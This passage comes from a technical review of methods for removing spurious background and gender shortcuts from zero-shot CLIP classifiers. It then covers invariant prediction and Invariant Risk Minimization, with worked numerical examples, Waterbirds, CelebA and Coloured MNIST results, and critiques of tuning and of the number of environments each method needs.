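where $I$ is the identity matrix. This splits the embedding into a background part, which the method discards, and a remainder.

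In two dimensions, let the first axis be the type of bird (positive for waterbirds) and the second the background (positive for water). The class texts are at $(0.8,\,0.6)$ for "waterbird" and $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$ for "landbird", so each text also points towards the usual background. A waterbird on land is at $(0.5,\,-0.87)$. Its score for "waterbird" is

$$0.5\times 0.8-0.87\times 0.6\approx -0.12$$

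and its score for "landbird" is +0.12, so the answer is "landbird". Removing the second axis moves the image to $(0.5,\,0)$. The score for "waterbird" becomes 0.40, and the answer is correct.

This works because $b$ is exactly perpendicular to the bird axis. In practice one has to estimate $b$, often from a prompt such as "a photo with a water background", and the estimate may contain some waterbird as well. Suppose it is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Its dot product with the "waterbird" text is 0.96, so removing it from that text leaves

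$$(0.8,\,0.6)-0.96\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.224,\,-0.168)$$

The length of this vector is 0.28, down from 1. Most of the class signal has gone along with the background, and any other difference between the two prompts now counts for more. The background also has a negative weight now. The waterbird on land gets the right answer, with a score of 0.26, but a waterbird on water at $(0.5,\,0.87)$ scores −0.03 and comes out as a landbird. (Projecting the image instead of the text gives the same scores.)

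Real prompts seem to have this bias. Dai and Joshi found that "a photo of a camel" was unusually similar to pictures of deserts without camels, and "a photo of a cow" to pictures of pastures without cows. They saw no such pattern between dogs and either forests or deserts.

They then projected background directions out of the Waterbirds images and classified the result with ordinary prompts. With a ViT encoder, removing the general text for each image's type of background, land or water, lowered worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 17.5%. Removing a more specific text, such as "a photo of a bamboo forest", raised it to 46.6%, and removing the embedding of a random picture of the same scenery raised it to 57.9%. The order was the same for a ResNet encoder. Pictures therefore gave better directions than text, but the experimenters had to know the type of background behind every bird.

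A variant without that knowledge removed the directions of 20 random nature pictures and used the linear classifier with standard training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.3% to 82.4% for the ViT, but only from 61.4% to 62.8% for the ResNet.

As a control in the CelebA experiment, projecting out the embedding of a string of random characters raised the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 61.7%. The string has nothing to do with gender, so part of the gain from projection must come from something other than removing gender information, perhaps a change in how often the classifier predicts "blond". Projecting out photographs of a bald man and a bald woman raised worst-group accuracy to 79.4%.

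### Methods that use prompts

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) describes two earlier methods that use projection. The biased prompts method (Chuang and colleagues, 2023) edits the embeddings of the class texts. The user writes prompts for the spurious feature, and the method removes the directions those prompts span. An extra step is meant to keep the edited embeddings within the usual text embedding space. RoboShot (Adila and colleagues, 2023) edits the image embeddings instead. A language model suggests harmful and helpful features for the task, and RoboShot removes the harmful directions and strengthens the helpful ones.

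Lu and colleagues' own method, TIE, shifts embeddings instead of projecting them. Let $v_a$ be the unit embedding of the prompt for background $a$. For an image $h$ with that background, TIE computes

$$h'=h-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb{E}[\,h\cdot v_a\mid a\,]$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the average component along $v_a$ among images with background $a$. Every image with the same background moves by the same amount, so differences between birds along that direction survive.

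The tilted example shows why this can help. The prompt for a land background is at $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. A landbird on land at $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$ has a component of 1.00 in that direction, and the waterbird on land has one of 0.40. If the two are equally common, the average component is 0.70. After the shift, their scores for "waterbird" are −0.25 and 0.55, so the model classifies both correctly. Projection with the same tilted direction misclassifies the landbird.

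But the result depends on the mix of birds. If 95% of the birds on land are landbirds, the average rises to 0.97 and the landbird falls just on the wrong side. Lu and colleagues compared the two classes in Waterbirds and found no significant difference in the component along $v_a$. That is reassuring, although a non-significant test doesn't prove that the averages are equal.

TIE needs the true background of every test image. A version called TIE* uses CLIP to predict the background by comparing the image with the background prompts, and a wrong prediction moves the image's embedding in the wrong direction.

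### Methods that use other images

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, correct the scores instead of the embeddings. Their method, DAT, has a prompt and a set of reference photographs for each group, such as waterbirds on land. It divides the similarity $s_{y,a}$ between the image and the prompt for class $y$ and background $a$ by a measure of how poorly the image fits among the references:

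$$\tilde s_{y,a}=\frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a}+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

$D_{y,a}$ compares the image's distance to its $k$-th nearest reference with the same distance for its neighbours, and is larger for an image that lies apart from the group. The constant $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 on Waterbirds, so a 1% increase in $D_{y,a}$ lowers the score by almost 10%. Resemblance to the reference photographs may then matter more than the prompts.

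These 224 photographs, 56 for each group, come from the benchmark's own training set. Because they are labelled examples of the task, the method isn't zero-shot in the usual sense. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call it zero-shot because it doesn't update the model. A second version, DAT*, predicts the backgrounds but still sorts the references by class. The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, a linear classifier trained on the same 224 photographs.

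Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, look for directions in the images themselves. They put the image embeddings in the rows of a matrix $A$ and approximate it as

$$A\approx ZY^\top$$

The columns of $Y$ are 50 perpendicular directions, and $Z$ contains the weight of each direction in each image's embedding. A rotation pushes most entries of $Z$ towards zero, so that each direction tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as butterflies feeding on flowers. The method then uses text descriptions to pick out the spurious concepts and rebuilds the embeddings without them. This is again a projection, but the text only selects the directions rather than defining them.

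### Methods that change the encoder's parts or the prompt

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, edit attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that combine information from different patches. The image embedding is a sum of contributions from these heads and other components, so one can compute how much each head favours "waterbird" over "landbird". The method works as follows:

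1. Take labelled validation photographs with unusual backgrounds and separate those the model got right from those it got wrong.
2. Find the heads that contribute most to the wrong answers, and replace their output with its average over the dataset.
3. Find the heads that contribute most to the right answers, and strengthen them along directions from a language model's descriptions of the classes.

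Strengthening the useful heads improved accuracy more than disabling the harmful ones did, which means that much of the gain didn't come from removing a shortcut. Editing randomly chosen heads performed poorly.

Ma and colleagues leave the image embedding alone and adjust the prompt for each test photograph. They take an auxiliary picture $x_e$, such as the background without the bird, and change the prompt to minimise

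$$\mathcal{L}=\text{KL}\big(P(y\mid x_e)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here $q$ gives every class the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. With the new prompt, the background alone should no longer favour either class. The method needs an outline of the object, but patches from the corners of the photograph can roughly substitute for the background.

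### What the published figures show

All results in the table are for CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder. The DAT results come from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, and the rest come from Lu and colleagues. "Prompt averaging" combines each class prompt with every value of the spurious feature and averages the results.

| Method | Needs, besides class prompts | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
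|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 31.9% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| RoboShot | A language model's suggestions | 45.2% | 64.4% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Biased prompts | Prompts for the spurious feature | 58.6% | 86.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| TIE* | Prompts for the spurious feature | 61.6% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 84.3% |
| Prompt averaging | Prompts for the spurious feature | 64.2% | 87.7% | 76.7% | 89.2% |
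| TIE | The same, and its true value in each test image | 78.8% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 86.2% |
| DAT* | Prompts, and references labelled by class | 79.8% | 87.9% | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| DAT | Prompts, and references labelled by group | 83.3% | 89.6% | 84.9% | 86.5% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy depends heavily on how much information the method is given. Giving TIE the true background raises its worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Among the methods without labels, the simplest one, prompt averaging, does best, but the ranking changes with the encoder. With a ResNet-50, the biased-prompts method reaches 64.8%, while TIE* (34.1%) and RoboShot (26.6%) fall below plain zero-shot classification (35.4%).

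The other methods have published Waterbirds results on different models. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy.

| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adjustment (Ma and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 40.0% / 67.7% | 65.3% / 78.2% |
| Prompt adjustment (Ma and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.9% / 83.7% | 58.9% / 87.8% |
| Concept removal | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 38.1% / 84.8% | 60.7% / 89.6% |
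| Attention-head editing | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.7% / 72.1% | 73.3% / 74.6% |
| Attention-head editing | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 44.5% / 72.3% | 74.6% / 84.1% |
| Attention-head editing | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 50.3% / 69.5% | 71.3% / 74.9% |

OpenCLIP is an open-source family of CLIP-type models. Its ViT-L/14 has the same architecture as the one in the previous table, but its worst-group accuracy before correction is 13 points higher, so comparing the final figures would be misleading. Results can differ even for models with the same name. Before any correction, worst-group accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds is 27.5% in *SAGE*, 38.1% in the study of concept removal and 41.4% in Lu and colleagues' tests, probably because the prompts or the trained weights differ.

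A method that works on one model can also fail badly on another. When Yeo and colleagues tried biased prompts on OpenCLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 73.3% for the ViT-L/14 model but fell from 50.3% to 18.1% for the larger ViT-H/14.

The CelebA results are weaker evidence that these methods remove shortcuts. Concept removal raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts, with none removed, already gave 74.9%. According to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, the worst group is dark-haired men, whom CLIP confuses with blond men. A model that associated blond hair with women should rarely make that mistake. A correction could raise accuracy for this group just by making the answer "blond" less likely.

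Yeo and colleagues left out CelebA because they saw no significant gender bias in zero-shot CLIP on it, and instead used generated pictures of men and women in the same occupations. For the ten occupations with the largest gaps, editing heads in the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 reduced the average difference in accuracy between men and women from 54.7 to 18.0 points. This is better evidence about gender because the occupation stays the same while the gender changes.

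### Who names the shortcut

Most of these methods require someone to identify the spurious feature first. That is easy on Waterbirds, where the benchmark's designers chose the feature. But on one Waterbirds photograph with a prominent watermark, Lu and colleagues found that removing the water background didn't shift the model's attention to the bird, whereas using the prompt "a photo with a watermark" did, and a user would have had to notice the watermark to try that prompt.

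The wording of the prompts affects accuracy even when the spurious feature is known. With ViT-L/14, the worst-group accuracy of TIE* ranged from 45.9% to 65.3% depending on the background prompts. Very general words such as "fluid" and "ground" gave the lowest accuracy.

A language model asked to suggest features may miss the important one or suggest the wrong one. RoboShot hardly reduced the gender gap in the occupation test, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to safeguards that stop the language model from flagging gender as a possible problem. Their own method asks GPT-4o for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. They give "water background" and "land background" as examples of its answers, and strengthening those directions would reinforce the shortcut.

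*SAGE* tries many prompt templates for each image, without naming any features, and keeps those with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. It assumes that a biased prompt separates the classes poorly, but a strong background can also separate them. In the two-dimensional example, texts that point only along the bird axis give the waterbird on land scores of 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1. Texts that point only along the background axis give −0.87 and 0.87, a difference of 1.74. The rule would therefore choose the texts that use the shortcut. It should work better where the animal affects the scores more than the background does.

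Another approach is to search for shortcuts that nobody has listed. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) initialise a linear classifier with the embeddings of the class names, train it on labelled images, and check which unrelated concepts its weights move towards. For "fire truck", one such concept was firemen. They then used generated pictures to test a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. It recognised every peafowl in plain pictures, but only 5.3% when firemen were present, and it called 93.4% of those pictures fire trucks. The search can find shortcuts that a validation set would miss. But it needs labelled training data, and it finds the shortcuts a model learned from that data, which may differ from those zero-shot CLIP learned from the web.

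The gains on Waterbirds also may not carry over to data with many classes and many kinds of background. Yeo and colleagues edited the harmful heads they had found on Waterbirds for use on CounterAnimal, the collection of animals on easy and hard backgrounds. Accuracy on the hard photographs rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and two other methods, biased prompts and RoboShot, lowered it for all three models. The background explains only part of why those photographs are hard, so even a perfect correction might not raise accuracy much, but a method that lowers accuracy is removing something useful.

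### When the background is useful

Removing the background also discards evidence that is often correct. When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds in Waterbirds, zero-shot accuracy rose for birds in unusual places but fell for waterbirds on water with all three encoders they tried.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many birds will be in unusual places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly classifies 90% of birds on their usual background and 40% of birds on an unusual one, and that removing the background makes both figures 80%. If 5% of birds are in unusual places, average accuracy falls from 87.5% to 80%. If half are, it rises from 65% to 80%. The two models are equally accurate on average when 20% of birds are in unusual places. A user who cares mainly about the worst group would accept the loss when only 5% are, but someone counting birds on a lake might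 not.

The edit also has to suit the task, since the background is the core feature for some tasks. Keeping the original embeddings and applying a separate edit for each task avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide which features to remove each time.

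## The view that comparing environments removes shortcuts

Most methods that edit embeddings need someone to name the shortcut first. Comparing environments instead requires knowing which source each training example came from. The idea comes from causal inference. A cause keeps its relation to its effect when the surroundings change, so if a feature predicts the label differently in one country or hospital than in another, the model should not use it.

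Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain this with photographs of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. Standard training pools the photographs, where green predicts cows very well. Comparing the two countries shows that the link between green and cows varies, while the link between shape and cows doesn't. Arjovsky and colleagues add that researchers usually destroy this information. The handwritten digits in the MNIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

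### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that some set $S^*$ of the measured variables determines the label $Y$ in the same way in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e=g\big(X^e_{S^*},\,\varepsilon^e\big)$$

The function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The distribution of the variables may change freely. In standard causal models, the direct causes of $Y$ meet this condition as long as no environment interferes with $Y$ itself.

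The procedure has three steps.

1. For every subset of the variables, fit a model of $Y$ and test whether its coefficients and errors are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Keep only the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, $S^*$ passes with at least 95% probability. When it passes, the final list contains no variables outside $S^*$. The list may well omit some variables in $S^*$, and with a single environment it is empty, because even the subset with no variables passes.

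In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $Y$ has one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$. $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The table gives the best coefficients for predicting $Y$ in two environments.

| Variables used | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
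| Both | 0.09 for $X_1$, 0.91 for $X_2$ | 0.05 for $X_1$, 0.95 for $X_2$ |

Only the cause has a stable coefficient. Standard training would still use both variables, because that reduces the error variance in the first environment from 10 to about 0.9. The resulting model fails badly wherever something other than $Y$ changes $X_2$.

Invariant causal prediction would reject $X_1$ too, because the noise in $Y$ is larger in the second environment. The method has more serious problems with photographs. The number of subsets it has to test doubles with each added variable, and an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. The method also looks for variables that cause the label, but pixels don't cause an animal to be a cow.

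### Invariant Risk Minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) to get around these problems. Instead of choosing among given variables, IRM learns features from the raw input. It requires only that the best classifier on those features be the same in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } \bar w \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

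- $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and $w$ is the classifier that turns the features into a prediction.
- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$.
- The sum rewards accurate prediction. Without the constraint, minimising it would be standard training, apart from how much each environment counts.
- The constraint says that no other classifier $\bar w$ on the same features would do better in any one environment. If the features include green pasture, the best weight for it differs between the two countries, so no single $w$ qualifies.

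For the usual loss functions, the constraint amounts to requiring that the average label, given the features, be the same in every environment.

Solving this directly is impractical, because every candidate $\Phi$ calls for a separate optimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

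Here $\Phi$ gives the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in environment $e$ would change if one scaled all the predictions up or down. When it is zero in every environment, a slight rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and at $\lambda=0$ IRMv1 is standard training.

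### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a version of MNIST with an artificial shortcut. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that a digit's shape agreed with its label 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

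Let $s$ be 1 if the shape indicates the second class and −1 otherwise, and define $c$ in the same way for colour. Given the label, shape and colour are independent, so their contributions to the log-odds add up:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid s,c)}{P(y=0\mid s,c)}=a\,s+b_e\,c$$

A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ has the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
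|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight for shape, $a$ | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Best weight for colour, $b_e$ | 2.20 | 1.39 | −2.20 |

In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and gets a weight of 1.73, so the model follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree. Its accuracy then falls from 85% in training to 10% in the test. No single weight for colour suits both training environments, so IRM should set that weight to zero and rely on shape.

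The published accuracies roughly follow this pattern.

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1, such as $\lambda$, partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose those for standard training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and a squared loss, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than standard training. But the IRMv1 network that best met its training objective did notably worse in the test environment than a model that always predicts zero.

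Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, cite a similar finding that other methods of this kind lose most of their gains on Coloured MNIST when they can't be tuned on the test environment. One realistic alternative is to set aside another environment for tuning, such as an extra hospital, but that leaves fewer for training. On ordinary benchmarks, standard training often matches IRM.

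### Three kinds of shortcut in text

The most systematic recent evidence in favour of IRM comes from Grunenwald and colleagues, who tested IRMv1 on text shortcuts from each of the three mechanisms they distinguish. They froze DistilBERT, a small language model that turns a text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. IRMv1 and standard training therefore differed only in the objective.

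The three tasks were judging whether an Amazon book review is helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each task had 70,000 to 101,000 training texts, split equally between two environments.

- **Label-generated.** The researchers inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of" throughout each text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, so that the real content would not win too easily.
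- **Confounding.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, and always in the test.
- **Selection.** The researchers inserted nothing. They kept mostly texts in which an existing feature fitted the label, such as helpful reviews with high star ratings or long descriptions of romances. Such texts made up 70% of one environment, 90% of the other and none of the test.

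Each cell below gives the accuracy of standard training followed by that of IRMv1.

| Mechanism | Task | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Reviews | 81.4% / 75.8% | 11.7% / 67.2% |
| Label-generated | News | 81.0% / 76.9% | 41.7% / 79.8% |
| Label-generated | Plots | 81.2% / 79.0% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Confounding | Reviews | 86.9% / 83.3% | 50.1% / 63.8% |
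| Confounding | News | 86.2% / 74.5% | 24.4% / 69.9% |
| Confounding | Plots | 74.0% / 71.8% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | Reviews | 84.3% / 78.8% | 54.4% / 72.1% |
| Selection | News | 92.6% / 88.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% |
| Selection | Plots | 79.4% / 71.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRMv1 was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut was reversed and 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate when it wasn't. By these figures, IRMv1 is more accurate on average if reversed texts make up more than a certain share of the data, which ranges from roughly 4% to 36% depending on the experiment.

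The results show that the mechanism matters less than one might expect, as long as the environments expose the shortcut. They also somewhat favor IRMv1, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$ by accuracy with the shortcut reversed, which a real user couldn't measure. They write that IRMv1 consistently beat standard training in these tuning runs, but in their own figures for confounding, standard training won all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 5 points at the chosen $\lambda$. Its accuracy there was 74% to 88%, so the shortcut was probably too weak to do much harm, and the penalty only lowered accuracy.

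They also varied the gap between the environments. With no gap, IRMv1 had no difference between environments to use, but even a small gap was often enough for it to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. The large amount of data probably helped a great deal. With 40,000 reviews per environment, a gap between 84.5% and 85.5% agreement is about four standard errors. With 500, the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 points, and chance could easily hide a one-point gap.

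Flipping more labels hurt standard training far more than IRMv1. In the tuning runs on reviews with a shortcut generated from the label, raising the proportion of flipped labels from zero to 25% cut the accuracy of standard training from 41.2% to 6.1%, while the accuracy of IRMv1 stayed at about 67%.

### Shortcuts that were not inserted words

Grunenwald and colleagues then studied a naturally occurring correlation, using a collection of 397,000 short biographies. The task was to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physicians from nurses. The biographies don't state gender separately, but names and pronouns reveal it. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data.

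IRMv1 did better than standard training on all ten pairs of professions, raising average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (43.9 points) than for the five with the least similar (26.9). On the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

The correlation between gender and profession occurs naturally, but the researchers built the environments from gender annotations. Someone with those annotations could balance the training data instead. The researchers also made 25% of the training labels wrong so that gender could compete with the content of the biographies as a predictor. In a single run with six professions, standard training reached 70.6% accuracy with the correlation reversed, compared with 17% for guessing, so gender mattered much less in that setting.

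Another experiment used actors' names, which have a meaning of their own, as the shortcut. In a small share of film reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's if the review was positive or Adam Sandler's if it was negative. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Test reviews | Standard training | IRMv1, $\lambda=100$ |
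|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name fits the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRMv1 depended much less on the name, but it was less accurate on unaltered reviews. The averages also combine opposite effects. A contradicting name lowered IRMv1's accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones, so for positive reviews the penalty had reversed the shortcut instead of removing it. A weaker penalty, $\lambda=10$, gave slightly better overall accuracy than standard training but left most of the dependence on the name. The researchers used $\lambda=1000$ for the biographies. A suitable value evidently varies a lot between tasks, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

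### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough in these experiments because the researchers varied one shortcut at a time, but real environments differ in many ways at once. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are features whose relation to the label varies.

For example, suppose that two background features, the amount of blue and the amount of sand, average $m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other. Both have variance 1 and are independent within each class.

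| | Blue, $m$ | Sand, $m$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Environment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Environment 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Each feature's relation to the label changes between the first two environments, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both. The sum's best weight is twice its mean divided by its variance, or $2\times 3/2=3$. If IRM trains on only these two environments, a model that uses the sum therefore meets the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than a model that ignores the background, so IRM selects it. Adding the third environment rules this model out, because the sum's best weight there is 4.

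Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that, with too few environments, a model that uses *only* such unstable features can meet the constraint and make fewer training errors than the ideal model. Photographs vary in a great many background features, and few photo collections come from as many sources.

Arjovsky and colleagues calculated that if the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them, about $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments are enough. For an embedding of 768 numbers and a representation of 10, that is about 835 environments. They called the result pessimistic, since two environments had been enough in their experiments on coloured digits. More recently, Fokoué argues that IRM, with hospitals as environments, would pick out the anatomical signs of pneumonia and drop the quirks of each hospital's equipment. But that argument depends on the hospitals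 being diverse enough, which is the point in dispute.

Work by Kamath and colleagues partly supports this view. They proved that if the inputs take finitely many values, and the data change between environments in a sufficiently regular way, almost any two environments determine which predictors are invariant. This is because a representation can group the inputs in only finitely many ways, so a coincidence like the one with blue and sand is very unlikely. When inputs can take infinitely many values, their theorem requires a continuum of environments. If the data change continuously but without that regularity, even a continuum may not be enough. The number of possible images is finite, but it is so large that the finite version of the theorem offers little reassurance about image models.

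### Nonlinear models

The original guarantee covers only linear representations and classifiers, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would narrow the possible solutions for neural networks too, but they couldn't prove it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nonlinear model can get around the penalty. They constructed one that ignores the background when it resembles those in training and otherwise predicts as a model trained the standard way would. On the training data, it looks almost perfectly invariant. With 1,000 background features, for instance, one version differs from the ideal model on fewer than one training example in a trillion. In an environment with sufficiently unfamiliar backgrounds, it behaves like the standard model on nearly every example, and if the background is also strongly associated with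 the wrong class, it gets almost every example wrong.

The theorem shows that such a solution exists and that the IRMv1 objective hardly penalises it, but not that a network would learn it in practice. The new backgrounds also have to be very different from the old ones. In the example with 1,000 features and two training environments, the bound guarantees failure-prone behaviour on 98% of test examples only when each feature shifts by about 3.2 standard deviations. The constructed model handles familiar backgrounds well even when they appear behind the wrong class. It would recognise a gull in the kind of forest it had seen behind woodpeckers, so the theorem is more worrying for new backgrounds than for rare combinations of classes and familiar backgrounds.

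### Where IRMv1 departs from invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which affects IRMv1 even with unlimited data. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two yes-or-no features. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The label is 1 or −1, and predictions closer to either value are more confident. The table shows how confidently each method follows the shape, and the resulting squared loss.

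| Method | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Training loss | Loss with colour at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour more than standard training does. Its penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the first environment, the correct values are 0.95 when the colour agrees and 0.38 when it doesn't. IRMv1's predictions are slightly too confident in the common case and not confident enough in the rare one, and these errors cancel exactly, as they do in the second environment. Adding more environments doesn't help as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

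In this example, all three methods choose the class that the shape indicates, so they are all 90% accurate and differ only in confidence. Standard training already does reasonably well here because shape is the stronger feature. In the original Coloured MNIST, where colour is stronger, IRMv1 and full IRM have the same solution. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the harder version, IRMv1 did about as well as standard training.

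The exact constraint can also fail when data is limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which it works and shifted the rates of agreement by at most half a percentage point, about as much as sampling error might. The linear version then had only one solution, which was to predict zero for everything. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, which is another reason the result depends on tuning.

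### When the label causes the features

Arjovsky and colleagues showed that a predictor that is invariant under all the changes they allow uses only the direct causes of the label. They argue that in most image collections the picture causes the label, because a person looked at the picture and wrote, for example, "gull". The bill in the picture can therefore be a cause of the label, even though being a gull is what causes the bird to have that bill.

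This doesn't work for a chest X-ray labelled with the result of a separate laboratory test. The disease causes both the shadow on the lung and the label, and even a reliable sign can violate the constraint. In the influenza example, fever has the same weight of 2.20 in winter and summer, but the constant term falls from −1.39 to −3.89 because the illness is rarer, so no single classifier is best in both seasons. Hospitals often differ in how common a disease is, so using them as environments can penalise the right features along with the wrong ones. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the class proportions equal for this reason. They also warn that IRM fails systematically if a confounder's effect on the label changes between environments.

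### Environments for zero-shot models

IRM needs labelled examples of the task and a record of which environment each one came from, and the user of a zero-shot model has neither. Someone with labelled photographs from several camera sites could train a classifier on CLIP's embeddings with IRMv1, much as Grunenwald and colleagues did with text. But that gives up the main convenience of zero-shot classification, which is not needing labelled examples, and the classifier would apply only to that task.

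The developer of a CLIP-type model could try to use environments during training instead. Web data come with captions, and sometimes with a date, language or website that could be used to divide them, but nothing indicates which division would expose a given shortcut. A random split is useless because both halves have the same correlations. A badly chosen split can be worse. If Coloured MNIST were divided by whether the shape agrees with the label, shape would predict the label perfectly in one group and be wrong every time in the other, so IRM would discard shape, which is the core feature.

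Peters and colleagues say that a single dataset can be split safely using only a variable that the label doesn't affect, such as one that precedes it in time. The year of a photograph would usually qualify. The website it came from might not, since a photograph of a gull is more likely than one of a woodpecker to be posted on a seabird society's website.

Some researchers have tried to infer environments from the data. Zhang and colleagues mention work by Creager and colleagues that improved worst-case performance with the IRM objective without labelled environments. A simple approach is to train a standard model and split the data into the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong. In the pooled Coloured MNIST data, that model would rely on colour. Colour would then agree with the label in all of one part and none of the other, while shape would agree 75% of the time in both, so IRM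 would correctly keep shape.

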